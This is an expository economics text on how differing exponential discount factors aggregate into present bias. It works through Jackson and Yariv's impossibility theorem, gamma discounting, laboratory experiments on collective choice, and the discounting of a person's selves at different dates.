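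Jackson and Yariv consider a similar extreme case in which the impetuous party wants some consumption now but does not care how much. The aggregate then discounts exponentially, except for a fixed loss of utility from consuming nothing today. They point out that this matches a model that Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter tested in experiments.

### Hyperbolic discounting from many parties

With a large population of parties, the sum can take a familiar form. Jackson and Yariv suppose that the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same utility function and the same weight. The multiplier for a utile t periods away is then the average of δᵗ over all the factors, which is the integral of δᵗ from 0 to 1:

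D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula that psychologists and economists often use to describe how individuals treat delayed rewards. The multipliers for successive days are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The implied discount factors from one day to the next are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and they rise toward 1 because some members of the population have factors arbitrarily close to 1. Although every member discounts exponentially, the population as a whole takes 10 utiles today over 15 tomorrow, is indifferent if both are delayed by a day, and waits for the 15 if both are delayed by two days.

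The equal weights in this example favor patient people, because one utile in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 to someone with a factor of 0.5 but 5 to someone with a factor of 0.8. Jackson and Yariv note that one could first multiply each party's utility by 1 − δ, so that everyone values this constant stream equally, and that behavior would be similar. In the example with evenly spread factors, the implied factors would then be 1/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, starting lower but still rising toward 1.

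This bias affects how to interpret data about groups. Suppose an economist surveys a population in which half the people have a daily discount factor of 0.5 and half have 0.8. She averages the value they put on a delayed utile and calculates the constant daily factor that would produce that average. She gets 0.65 for a delay of one day, 0.667 for two days and 0.747 for ten days. Jackson and Yariv use Jensen's inequality to prove that this estimate cannot fall as the delay grows. She might conclude that people are present-biased when none of them is. But Jackson and Yariv also note that a population of identical quasi-hyperbolic discounters would produce a similar pattern, so she cannot tell from averages alone which population she has surveyed.

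Jackson and Yariv suggest that the same mechanism could explain present bias within a person who balances several motives. One possible test is to check whether the implied discount factor rises gradually or jumps once after the first period, although a sum of many motives could resemble either pattern.

### Why separable aggregates are weighted sums

Adding up utilities is only one way of combining preferences, so the bias might seem to be a peculiarity of utilitarianism. Jackson and Yariv show that a much weaker assumption leads to the same place. They consider any separable aggregate, which values a stream as

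V(C) = d₀·u(c₀) + d₁·u(c₁) + d₂·u(c₂) + …,

using the parties' shared utility function u and any multipliers at all. Provided that at least two parties have different discount factors, such an aggregate satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. It must therefore be either a dictatorship or present-biased.

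For example, suppose an aggregate of the pair in the running example multiplies tomorrow's utility by 0.65 and the following day's by 0.5. A weighted sum that multiplies tomorrow's utility by 0.65 must weight the two parties equally, so it would multiply the following day's by 0.445. Suppose also that the pair can gain 13 utiles tomorrow by giving up 3.6 today and 10 the day after tomorrow. This trade is worth −3.6 + 6.5 − 2.5 = 0.4 to the impatient party and −3.6 + 10.4 − 6.4 = 0.4 to the patient party, so both want to accept it. But its value under the aggregate is −3.6 + 8.45 − 5 = −0.15, so the aggregate ranks it below no trade.

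Unanimity requires that the aggregate never reject an offer that every party finds acceptable. An offer is a list of utility gains and losses x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Party i values it at x₀ + δᵢx₁ + δᵢ²x₂ + …, and the aggregate values it at d₀x₀ + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, the aggregate meets the unanimity requirement for all offers over a finite number of periods only if its multipliers are a sum of the parties' lists (1, δᵢ, δᵢ², …), each multiplied by a nonnegative weight.

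For this result, Jackson and Yariv assume that utility can take any real value, which guarantees that every offer is possible. This conflicts with their general model, where consumption lies between 0 and 1, so a continuous utility function is bounded. The argument above still holds when utility is bounded, because reducing all the gains and losses in an offer by the same proportion changes nobody's opinion of it, so small changes to a stream are enough.

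The result does not cover aggregates that depend on how utility is distributed among the parties, such as one that depends only on the utility of whoever gets least. Such aggregates generally cannot be evaluated one period at a time, because what a party gets in one period affects how much it matters that the party gets more in another.

### Disputed and uncertain discount rates

Jackson and Yariv trace the problem of finding a single discount rate for a varied population to Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964, who asked how a government should discount the returns on public investment. Both found it difficult to derive a constant rate when citizens discount differently, and they suggested that a sensible representative of the population might need a rate that varies over time. Jackson and Yariv add that the representative of a population with a shared utility function will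 always be present-biased, even without uncertainty.

Their model assumes that everyone consumes the same stream, but the group grows more patient over time even without this assumption. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) consider a group that owns a resource in common and has a planner divide consumption efficiently among its members and over time. If a single person would choose the same total consumption in each period as the planner, that person's rate of time preference must approach the lowest rate in the group as time goes on. This happens because the planner lets impatient members consume relatively more early on, so patient members have a growing share of what remains.

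A well-known argument about long-term public projects uses the same arithmetic. A discount rate r corresponds to a discount factor of e⁻ʳ, so a higher rate means less patience. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists about which rate to use and found that even if every individual believes in a constant rate, the wide spread of opinion makes the effective rate fall considerably over time.

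Suppose the right annual rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. A payment of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $368 today at the lower rate and less than $1 at the higher, so its average value is about $184. At the average rate of 4 percent, it would be worth only $18. The higher rate adds almost nothing to the average value, so the effective rate for delaying the payment another year is barely above 1 percent.

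The replies to Weitzman's survey roughly followed a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. If discount rates have a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective rate after t years is μ/(1 + tσ²/μ). Jackson and Yariv's hyperbolic example is the special case in which discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corresponding rates then have a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so the effective rate is 1/(1 + t).

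The average has a different meaning in the two arguments, however. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2014) presents Weitzman's argument as a calculation of a project's expected net present value when the discount rate is uncertain. On this reading, a single decision-maker does not know which rate is correct, and the weights are probabilities. In Jackson and Yariv's model, each party knows its own discount factor, and the weights determine how much each party counts. A decision-maker who is unsure of a fact, such as future interest rates, is not being inconsistent if she revises her plan because she has learned more. But the impatient party's discount factor of 0.5 is not a hypothesis, so later evidence could not refute it.

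Economists in a survey may disagree both about future returns and about how much later generations should count. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) treats their replies as preferences and describes the very long-run outcome as a "dictatorship of the patient". The impatient still influence any comparison between the distant future and the present, however, so the aggregate does not always follow the patient. If the disagreement is about values, a government that re-aggregates the same opinions every year will plan to be patient later, then apply the higher short-run rate again when the time comes.

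### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had subjects choose for others to see how people combine different discount factors. In the design their 2011 paper describes, 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between payoffs for groups of three. At the end of each round, the computer paired subjects at random, gave each a place in the group, and paid each what the partner had chosen for that place, so no subject's choice affected her own pay.

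A blue token represented consumption in the first period, a red token consumption in the second and a grey token consumption in the third. A group member with a discount factor of δ received 1 cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. Using tokens avoided real delays, which can mislead experimenters because people waiting for money can borrow or use savings in the meantime. It also kept any present bias subjects might have had about their own rewards from being mistaken for an effect of aggregation. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. In additional sessions, subjects saw the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

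One pair of questions involved a member with a discount factor of 0.2 and another with a discount factor of 0.9. The third member received the same amount whatever the planner chose.

| Option | Factor 0.2 | Factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 red tokens | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 grey tokens | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

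A planner who wants the largest total chooses the 105 tokens in the first question and the 160 in the second, which is the present-biased pattern. More than a third of the subjects chose this way. A planner who cares only about the person who gets least chooses the 105 tokens both times, so there is no reversal.

Two more pairs of this kind used different starting amounts for the members. Across all three pairs, Jackson and Yariv found that three quarters of the 60 subjects were present-biased. Only one subject always made matching choices, and the rest were future-biased or showed no clear pattern.

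Jackson and Yariv also estimated how much each subject cared about the total payoff and how much about inequality, which they measured by the standard deviation of the three payoffs. Just under a third of the subjects acted as if only the total mattered. Most of the others gave inequality a small weight, and a minority gave it a large one. This model fitted 82 percent of the choices when each subject had a separate weight, and about 72 percent when everyone had the same weight.

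The experiment is good evidence that people who decide for others pay attention to the total, and that this leads them to the reversal the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about why an individual is present-biased, because the planners were comparing sums of money for strangers, with no delay and no temptation, and the experimenters had fixed the discount factors. It is still unknown whether a person's own motives combine in the same way.

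### Choices repeated over time

Millner and Heal's objection that once-and-for-all choices test stationarity rather than time consistency applies to all these questions. A planner who chose the 160 grey tokens over the 105 red ones in effect planned for the group to wait from the second period to the third. She never reached the second period, so nobody knows whether she would have kept to the plan.

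Experiments can help show how much one session of choices reveals about later behavior. In Halevy's main experiment, 62 percent of the students with stationary choices kept to them four weeks later, compared with 29 percent of the others. In the repetition, the shares were 65 and 12 percent. Time invariance predicted consistency better than stationarity did in the main experiment, where 77 percent of the time-invariant students were consistent, compared with 23 percent of the others.

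The students who departed from stationarity did not mainly favor the present either. Only 22 of these 51 students were more impatient about immediate money than later money. Of the 61 who changed their earlier choices, 37 became more impatient when the money was close, a share that Halevy could not statistically distinguish from one half.

A student can also look present-biased without being inconsistent. In Halevy's example, someone who does not yet trust the experimenter prefers cash now to a promise for next week. She may be happy to wait from week four to week five, because she assumes that an experimenter who is still paying in week four will also pay in week five. When week four comes, she still agrees with that choice. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015), which reports a field experiment, concludes that when people face liquidity constraints, a failure of stationarity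 or of time consistency alone is also not enough to identify hyperbolic discounting.

For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013) brought 60 subjects in Rennes to three sessions four weeks apart. The subjects chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. The groups decided by majority vote after members told each other how they intended to vote. Individuals were impatient and tended to be inconsistent, while the groups were patient and highly consistent.

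This is compatible with the result about weighted sums, because a vote counts which option each member prefers but not how strongly. Postponing two single payments by the same amount changes how much an exponential discounter stands to gain or lose by waiting, but not which payment she prefers, so it cannot change her vote. This only partly explains the groups' consistency, since their members were often inconsistent when they chose alone. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues partly attribute the consistency to the voting procedure, which helped members converge on a decision and keep to it.

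## Jackson and Yariv's impossibility theorem

A weighted sum of utilities with different discount factors is not stationary, but utilities can be combined in other ways. Suppose the pair with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 multiplies its utilities. A reward of 10 utiles today scores 10 × 10 = 100, and a reward of 15 tomorrow scores 7.5 × 12 = 90, so the pair takes the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the scores are 5 × 8 = 40 and 3.75 × 9.6 = 36, and the pair still takes the 10.

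The reversal returns if the pair also gets 20 utiles today whichever reward it chooses. The 10 tomorrow scores 25 × 28 = 700 and the 15 the day after scores 23.75 × 29.6 = 703, so the pair waits. The product is therefore not stationary, because its ranking of two streams can reverse when 20 is put in front of both, even though putting 0 in front keeps the ranking the same.

Jackson and Yariv prove that no smooth formula avoids this kind of failure unless it violates unanimity or follows a single party.

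### Assumptions and conclusion

All the parties evaluate the same stream, in which consumption in each period lies between 0 and 1. They need not share the goods, provided each party can predict how much utility it will get from the group spending a given amount in a given period, as in a household that always divides its monthly budget in the same way. When the parties are motives within one person, they do share their consumption.

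Every party discounts exponentially, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The parties may have different utility functions, but each function must increase with consumption and be twice continuously differentiable, which means that its slope has no jumps or kinks.

The aggregate is a collective utility function V, which assigns a number to every stream given the parties' preferences. V must be twice continuously differentiable, but it can otherwise combine the parties' utilities in any way, for example by adding them, multiplying them or subtracting a smooth penalty for inequality.

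The aggregate must also satisfy unanimity, as well as stationarity and independence, the two conditions that Jackson and Yariv together call time consistency.

Under these assumptions, V discounts streams exponentially, with the same discount factor as at least one party. If all the parties have different factors, V also has that party's utility function, up to a change of scale, so it is a dictatorship. If several parties share the factor, V's utility function can be a mixture of theirs. With factors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, V could discount at 0.5 and average the first two parties' utility functions. The third party's preferences would then have no influence except where unanimity already applies.

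The smoothness assumption excludes some familiar rules, such as ranking streams by the lowest utility any party gets from them, which can have a kink where two parties tie. This rule is not generally stationary either. Suppose the impatient party gets twice as many utiles as the patient one from any consumption. When they arrive, the two rewards are worth 20 and 30 to the impatient party and 10 and 15 to the patient one. If the early reward comes today, the lowest utility is 10 from taking it and 12 from waiting, so the rule ranks waiting higher. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the lowest utilities are 8 for the early reward and 7.5 for the later one, so the rule ranks the early reward higher.

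### Discount factors outside the parties' range

The proof begins with Koopmans's theorem, which implies that a continuous V meeting the two conditions must discount exponentially, with one discount factor and one utility function. Any compromise between the parties' discount factors must therefore be a single discount factor. For the pair, the obvious candidate is the average, 0.65.

If the parties and the aggregate share the same utility function, the earlier result about separable aggregates excludes this compromise, because only weighted sums satisfy unanimity and none of them has a constant discount factor of 0.65. Jackson and Yariv's proof also covers parties with different utility functions. It constructs two streams that every party ranks in the opposite order from the aggregate.

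It is easy to find a choice on which the aggregate overrules both parties if it is more patient than both or less patient than both. Say the parties' discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. An aggregate with a factor of 0.9 values 12 utiles tomorrow at 10.8 and prefers them to 10 today, but the parties value them at 6 and 9.6, so both would take the 10. An aggregate with a factor of 0.4 values 22 utiles tomorrow at 8.8 and prefers 10 today, but the parties value the 22 at 11 and 17.6, so both would wait.

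If two parties have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, an aggregate with a factor between these accepts every two-period trade that both parties accept. Someone with a factor of δ values a gain of a utiles today and b tomorrow at a + bδ, where either a or b may be negative. This value is linear in δ, so if it is positive at 0.5 and 0.8, it is also positive everywhere between them.

### The three-period swap

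With three periods, the value of a trade can fall below zero for discount factors between those of the two parties. Suppose the pair can gain 41.25 utiles today and 100 the day after tomorrow by giving up 130 tomorrow.

| Who values the swap | Today: +41.25 | Tomorrow: −130 | Day after: +100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient party, factor 0.5 | 41.25 | −65 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Patient party, factor 0.8 | 41.25 | −104 | 64 | 1.25 |
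| Aggregate, factor 0.65 | 41.25 | −84.5 | 42.25 | −1 |

Both parties gain 1.25 utiles from accepting, but the aggregate counts the swap as a loss of 1, so it violates unanimity.

To someone with a factor of δ, the swap is worth

41.25 − 130δ + 100δ² = 100(δ − 0.65)² − 1.

This quadratic in δ has its minimum, −1, at 0.65 and crosses zero at 0.55 and 0.75. Anyone whose discount factor is below 0.55 or above 0.75 wants the swap, and anyone in between does not.

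The form of the quadratic can also be used to find such a swap. A change of +42.25, −130 and +100 utiles is worth 100(δ − 0.65)², which is zero to the aggregate and positive to anyone with a different factor. If the first payment is reduced by 1 utile, the aggregate loses but both parties still gain. A third party with a factor of 0.7 would value the original change at only 0.25, so the reduction would have to be smaller, say 0.2 utiles. All three parties would then gain and the aggregate would still lose. A small enough reduction always exists because there are finitely many parties and none has a factor of exactly 0.65.

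Jackson and Yariv give another argument in their 2012 slides for parties with different discount factors. The lists of discount weights (1, 0.5, 0.25), (1, 0.8, 0.64) and (1, 0.65, 0.4225) are linearly independent, so for any three values, some change over three periods has those values for the two parties and the aggregate. We can therefore choose a change that makes both parties gain and the aggregate lose. This argument needs another period for every additional party, whereas the quadratic argument needs only three for any number of parties.

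The impatient party accepts mainly because of the immediate payment, and the patient party mainly because of the last. The aggregate's discount factor is halfway between theirs. The immediate payment is worth no more to the aggregate than to either party, and the last payment is worth less to the aggregate than it is to the parties on average, because the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. The parties multiply the last payment by 0.25 and 0.64, or 0.445 on average, while the aggregate multiplies it by 0.65² = 0.4225. On 100 utiles, the difference is 2.25, so the parties gain 1.25 while the aggregate loses 1.

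Dividing the three changes by a thousand makes the swap fit a model in which consumption lies between 0 and 1. Small changes also solve the problem of different utility functions. Jackson and Yariv start from a stream with the same consumption in every period. The smoothness assumption implies that a small amount of extra consumption near that stream adds utility at the same rate on each day, so a party's total gain is approximately this rate multiplied by the quadratic. The rate can differ between parties, but it is positive, so whether a party gains depends only on its discount factor.

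The same construction works if the aggregate's factor is outside the parties' range, so it covers every case in which the factor matches nobody's.

### The dictator's utility function

We could still try to give the aggregate one party's discount factor and another's utility function. Suppose it has the impatient party's factor of 0.5 and the patient party's utility function. An extra unit of consumption always gives the patient party 1 utile, but gives the impatient party 3 utiles when consumption is low and 1 when consumption is high. Counting today as day 0, consumption is high on day 3 and low on the other days.

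A small change to consumption over the first five days could be measured in thousandths of the maximum daily consumption, so that the value of an extra unit hardly changes.

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in consumption | +1 | −4 | +4 | −2 | +2 | |
| Value to impatient party | 3 | −6 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Value to patient party | 1 | −3.2 | 2.56 | −1.024 | 0.819 | 0.155 |
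| Value to aggregate | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

On the last two days, the change moves consumption from a day with plenty to a day with little. The impatient party likes this because an extra unit is worth three times as much to it on day 4. The aggregate doesn't, because it has copied a utility function in which every unit is worth the same. The patient party also dislikes the move, but the changes on the first three days compensate it. Those changes are another three-period swap, worth nothing to anyone with a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.36 utiles to the patient party. Both parties therefore want the whole package, but the aggregate rejects it.

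Jackson and Yariv use this construction for any aggregate that has one party's discount factor but not its utility function. If the two utility functions differ by more than a change of scale, there are two levels of consumption at which the relative value of an extra unit is different for the party and the aggregate. Moving a little consumption between days at these levels raises the party's utility and lowers the aggregate's. Adding a swap over the first three days that is large enough compared with the move makes all the parties with other discount factors prefer the combined change. So if no other party has the same discount factor, the aggregate must also have this party's utility function, which makes the party a dictator.

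### Which problems escape the theorem

The theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns a rule that must work for every possible combination of individual preferences, and its dictator is the same person in all of them. Jackson and Yariv's dictator can change with the preferences. For example, in a group of three with different discount factors, following the party with the median factor meets all their conditions, but that party may change if a new member replaces an old one. This rule makes one member of each group a dictator, but it selects that member by discount factor rather than by name. Majority voting is not equivalent to following the median party, because Jackson and Yariv show that if the parties share a utility function but no majority shares a discount factor, there are streams A, B and C such that majorities prefer A to B,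 B to C and C to A.

The result depends on the parties having different discount factors. If they all have a factor of 0.8 but different utility functions, an aggregate can use 0.8 and the average of those functions. This aggregate is stationary, respects unanimity and takes everyone into account.

Any difference in the discount factors is enough for the theorem, but the conflict can be very small. Suppose the two parties have factors of 0.79 and 0.80 and the aggregate factor is 0.795. The change (+63.2025, −159, +100) over three consecutive days is then worth nothing to the aggregate and only 0.0025 utiles to each party, so unanimity is violated only slightly even though the change moves more than 150 utiles. The conflict grows if the three dates are further apart, because small differences in daily factors compound.

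The theorem also requires more than two periods. If the parties have the same utility function and consume in only two periods, the average discount factor respects unanimity, as the straight-line argument shows. It also respects unanimity if each option is a single reward at one date, even when the dates are far apart. For example, 10 utiles today are worth more than 12 tomorrow at both 0.5 and 0.8, so the same must be true at 0.65, because the value of the later reward rises with the factor.

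The reversal in the running example came from using a weighted sum, and a single discount factor would have avoided it without violating unanimity. If the pair used a factor of 0.65 for every choice between 10 utiles and 15 a day later, it would always take the 10. It would value the options at 10 and 9.75 if the first came today, and at 6.5 and about 6.34 if both came a day later. A single factor can violate unanimity only when the pair compares streams with consumption at several dates. Jackson and Yariv suggest that this could help reconcile studies that find people consistent in simple tasks with others that find them inconsistent in more complicated decisions.

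More generally, Jackson and Yariv report that consistent aggregation is possible when any two available streams differ only by a shift of consumption in one direction, earlier or later. The three-period swap violates this condition because it moves consumption from the middle period both earlier and later. They also say the full theorem holds for any finite number of periods, five or more. Their argument about the utility function uses five periods, but they think three might be enough with a different proof.

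### Separate consumption and different probabilities

In 2011, Stéphane Zuber published a related theorem about parties who each have their own consumption. As Pakhnin describes it in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2021), Zuber allows the parties to have any preferences over time and combines them with equal weights. The aggregate then respects unanimity and is stationary, time invariant and time consistent if and only if every party discounts exponentially with the same factor.

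The problem with different discount factors is easier to see in this setting because the group can change one party's consumption without changing the others'. Suppose unanimity requires the aggregate to favor any change that benefits one party and affects nobody else. The aggregate then has to discount at 0.5 when only the impatient party's consumption changes and at 0.8 when only the patient party's does, but Koopmans's theorem allows it only one factor. A dictatorship doesn't satisfy this unanimity condition either, because a dictator who cares only about her own consumption is indifferent to changes that benefit only someone else.

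This argument does not work when everyone consumes the same amount, because no change then affects one party alone, so Jackson and Yariv need the three-period swap. Their theorem does not follow from Zuber's, but they point out that a version of his follows from theirs, because the streams he considers include those in which everyone consumes the same amount.

Pakhnin illustrates the practical difference by comparing a village meadow with a fishing ground. The villagers can divide the meadow into plots, and each can graze cattle according to her own patience. They can't divide the fishing ground because the fish move around, so they have to agree on a single rate of harvest. A person's consumption can't be divided among her motives either, so the theorem about common consumption is the one that applies to a single person.

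Jackson and Yariv also compare their theorem with Philippe Mongin's 1995 result that people's different subjective probabilities cannot in general be combined into one representative probability. The two problems are similar because discount multipliers, once rescaled to add up to 1, weight periods as probabilities weight possible states of the world. For example, a discount factor of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 to today, 0.25 to tomorrow, 0.125 to the day after and so on. Jackson and Yariv say that neither result can be translated into the other, because Mongin's would require a form of continuity in time that their separate periods lack, and because he needs some additional conditions.

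When people have the same utility function, averaging can aggregate their probabilities but not their discounting. Suppose two people put the probability of rain at 0.5 and 0.8 and value the possible winnings equally. An aggregate with a probability of 0.65 accepts every bet on rain that both accept, because the expected value of a bet is linear in the probability. Averaging also works for any number of states, since the average of two probability distributions is a probability distribution. But the average of two exponential lists of multipliers with different discount factors is not exponential, so it violates stationarity.

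### From stationarity to broken plans

The proof never compares rankings made at different dates. This supports Millner and Heal's point that the theorem rules out stationarity, and that time inconsistency follows only if the aggregate preferences are also time invariant.

Jackson and Yariv nevertheless conclude that a planner who takes more than one party into account will change her mind over time about what is best, and that many groups will either need commitment devices or reverse their decisions.

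Jackson and Yariv describe time invariance in a footnote as agents not having dated utility functions. Millner and Heal object that the footnote does not make clear how much the main conclusion depends on this condition. They also point out that even when agents have undated utility functions, their aggregate ranking can depend on the date.

The assumption is easy to overlook because a single exponential discounter doesn't need it as a separate condition. Pakhnin explains that a decision-maker faces a new problem at each date and so has a sequence of utility functions, one for each date. One can get Tuesday's function from Monday's by dropping Monday's term or by starting the formula again on Tuesday. The two methods give the same ranking under exponential discounting, but different rankings for the equal-weight sum of the pair. Dropping Monday's term from that sum leaves multipliers of 0.65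 for Tuesday and 0.445 for Wednesday, while starting again gives 1 and 0.65. Pakhnin sees no reason in advance to assume that a planner starts again with the same weights.

Millner and Heal's criticism of the interpretation seems right, but they make the theorem sound easier to prove than it is. They say that the proof requires little more than Koopmans's result, because a stationary ranking has only one discount factor and a non-dictatorial aggregate has to reflect several. But a single factor of 0.65 also reflects both of the pair's factors, because it would change if either of them did. Koopmans's theorem does not exclude that compromise, and the three-period swap is needed to show that the compromise violates unanimity.

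They have a stronger case when they call the independence condition irrelevant to time consistency in this setting. The swap starts from a stream with the same consumption every day. Adding another day of that consumption at the start leaves the stream unchanged, so stationarity and smoothness alone force the aggregate to use a single discount factor for small changes near this stream. If that factor were 0.65, the aggregate would reject the swap whether or not it satisfied independence elsewhere.

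The assumption of time invariance matters just as much when the parties are motives within one person. In an early abstract of *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv infer that decision-makers with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent. This follows for someone who gives her personalities the same weights every day, but she could keep to her plans if she increased the weights of the more patient ones at the right rate.

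## When the parties are one person's selves at different dates

When Jackson and Yariv apply their theorem to one person, the parties they have in mind are her lasting motives, not her selves at different dates. Her wish for health and her wish for comfort, for example, both last from Monday to Tuesday, and each yields a ranking of everything she might consume from Monday on.

Dated selves differ from motives in ways that keep the theorem from applying to them directly. The theorem assumes that every party discounts exponentially from the first day of the stream. But Wednesday's self may put full value on Wednesday's consumption and none on Monday's or Tuesday's, which is over before that self exists. Monday's self, in turn, is gone by Tuesday, so it affects Tuesday's decision only if the person still gives weight to what she wanted on Monday. Dated selves can therefore produce inconsistency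 even when their discount factors are identical, and they can sometimes avoid it when their factors differ.

### Dropping a past self

Suppose a person has three selves, at dates 0, 1 and 2. Each has a discount factor of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and none cares about dates before its own.

| | Utile at date 0 | Utile at date 1 | Utile at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to self 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
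| Value to self 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value to self 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of all three | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Sum without self 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At date 0, she can plan to take either 10 utiles at date 1 or 8 at date 2. The 10 are worth 5 to self 0, 10 to self 1 and nothing to self 2, or 15 in all. The 8 are worth 2, 4 and 8 to the same selves, or 14 in all, so she plans to take the 10. At date 1, she adds up only the values to selves 1 and 2. The 10 are now worth 10 and the 8 are worth 4 + 8 = 12, so she abandons the plan and waits for the 8.

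If she had gone on counting self 0, the totals would still be 15 and 14 and she would keep to the plan. Self 0 prefers the 10 by 3 utiles, self 1 prefers the 10 by 6, and self 2 prefers the 8 by 8, so without self 0 the 8 wins by 2. If self 0's weight falls from 1 to k instead of to zero, the totals at date 1 are 10 + 5k and 12 + 2k, and she keeps to the plan as long as k is above two thirds.

The reversal goes in the opposite direction from present bias, since she becomes more willing to wait as the rewards get closer. At every date she adds up the wishes of the present self and all later ones, so her rule is time invariant. It is not stationary, because at date 0 she would pass up 10 utiles immediately for 8 at date 1, yet she prefers the 10 when both rewards are moved one date later. A rule that is time invariant but not stationary cannot be time consistent.

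### One ranking for a whole life

She can prevent such reversals by fixing the list of selves and their weights once and never changing them. Let Uᵢ(C) be the value that self i gives to a whole life C, and let her rank lives by

W(C) = w₀·U₀(C) + w₁·U₁(C) + w₂·U₂(C) + …

At date 1, she chooses among lives that all begin with what she consumed at date 0, and W ranks those lives as it did before. So if a plan was best at date 0, the rest of it is still best among the remaining options at date 1. This holds even if the selves have different discount factors and different tastes, because the argument depends only on W staying the same.

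Such a ranking, like that of the person with fixed weights for calendar dates, is time consistent but usually neither stationary nor time invariant. The same method works for motives, and there it means letting their weights change over time. For selves at different dates, it requires the person to keep acting on the wishes of past selves and to guess the wishes of future ones.

### Counting later selves

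Governments often discount the returns on public investment at the market interest rate, which reflects what people choose for themselves. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) argues that this practice lacks justification unless people's preferences, including those about choices already made, never change.

Suppose self 0, with a discount factor of 0.5, takes 10 utiles at date 0 rather than 15 at date 1. Self 1 will endorse that choice only if it values one of yesterday's utiles at more than 1.5 of today's. If its preferences matched self 0's exactly, it would value one of yesterday's utiles at 2 of today's. If it values yesterday's utiles no more than today's, it will wish self 0 had waited. The utility function in *The Social Discount Rate* allows for this kind of regret about past high spending, which is called retrospective time inconsistency.

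Caplin and Leahy conclude that governments should discount the future less than private citizens do. In their view, the plan a person chooses for herself is the most short-sighted of the Pareto optimal plans. If she follows her present self alone, her plan is Pareto optimal among her selves because any departure from it makes the present self worse off. It is the most short-sighted such plan because giving weight to later selves can only favor later consumption.

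Counting later selves, with suitable weights, also lets a person keep to her plans after she stops counting past ones. Suppose the selves go on forever, each with a discount factor of 0.5. At date 0, the person gives self 0 a weight of 1, self 1 a weight of 0.3, self 2 a weight of 0.24, and every later self 0.8 times the weight of the one before. A utile at date 1 then counts for 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and a utile at date 2 for 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.64, so she discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.8. At date 1, she can drop self 0, give the new present self a weight of 1, the next one 0.3, and so on, and she will discount by the same factor again.

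This aggregate respects unanimity among the selves, does not simply adopt any one self's preferences, and is stationary, so Jackson and Yariv's impossibility does not apply to selves who share a utility function and ignore the past. Any aggregate discount factor above 0.5 would work. At 0.5 the later selves get no weight, and below 0.5 some of them would need a negative weight. The selves' own factors can differ, provided the aggregate's factor is at least as high as each of theirs, although she may then have to recalculate the weights at each date. It is hard to explain why tomorrow's self should count for 0.3 today and for 1 tomorrow, except that these weights keep her from changing the plan.

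### Selves who do not exist yet

The person also has to guess what her later selves will want, and her choice may affect what they want. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that people should decide by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, which would frustrate her as she is now. But she expects that the training would lead her to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her later self slightly better than conservation suits her present self.

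Pettigrew gives each possible future its own list of selves and weights, then averages over the futures according to their probabilities. This preserves the fixed ranking as long as the person never changes those weights. She also needs a common scale for the utilities of a self who prizes conformity and one who prizes independence. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem.

Uncertainty about later selves can make a consistent person look inconsistent. In the three-date example, suppose self 0 still counts after date 0, and self 1 is equally likely to have a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.9. The 8 utiles at date 2 are then worth 14 or 17.2 in total, an average of 15.6, while the 10 at date 1 are worth 15. At date 0, the person therefore expects to do better by waiting. If self 1 turns out to be impatient, she takes the 10. This follows her best plan, which was to wait only if self 1 proved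 patient. If she had committed to the 8 at date 0, she could not have switched. An observer who sees her switch cannot tell whether she learned that self 1 is impatient or stopped counting self 0.

An infinite list of selves creates a different problem. Suppose each self values any life at between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a life that every self values at 1 and a life that every self values at one half would both have infinite totals. To give every life a finite total, the weights must add up to a finite number, say 1. Some finite group at the start of the list then holds at least 0.99 of the weight. If that group's weighted total is more than 0.01 higher for one life than for another, the remaining selves cannot change the ranking. With weights in the proportions 1, 0.3, 0.24 and so on, the first twenty selves hold 99 percent of the total. Weights that decline more slowly make this group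 larger, but still finite.

The early selves do not decide everything. If they discount heavily, they are almost indifferent between two lives that differ only after date 100, so the later selves settle the choice. The early selves control late decisions only if they care strongly about late dates, like a twenty-year-old who is determined to die an atheist.

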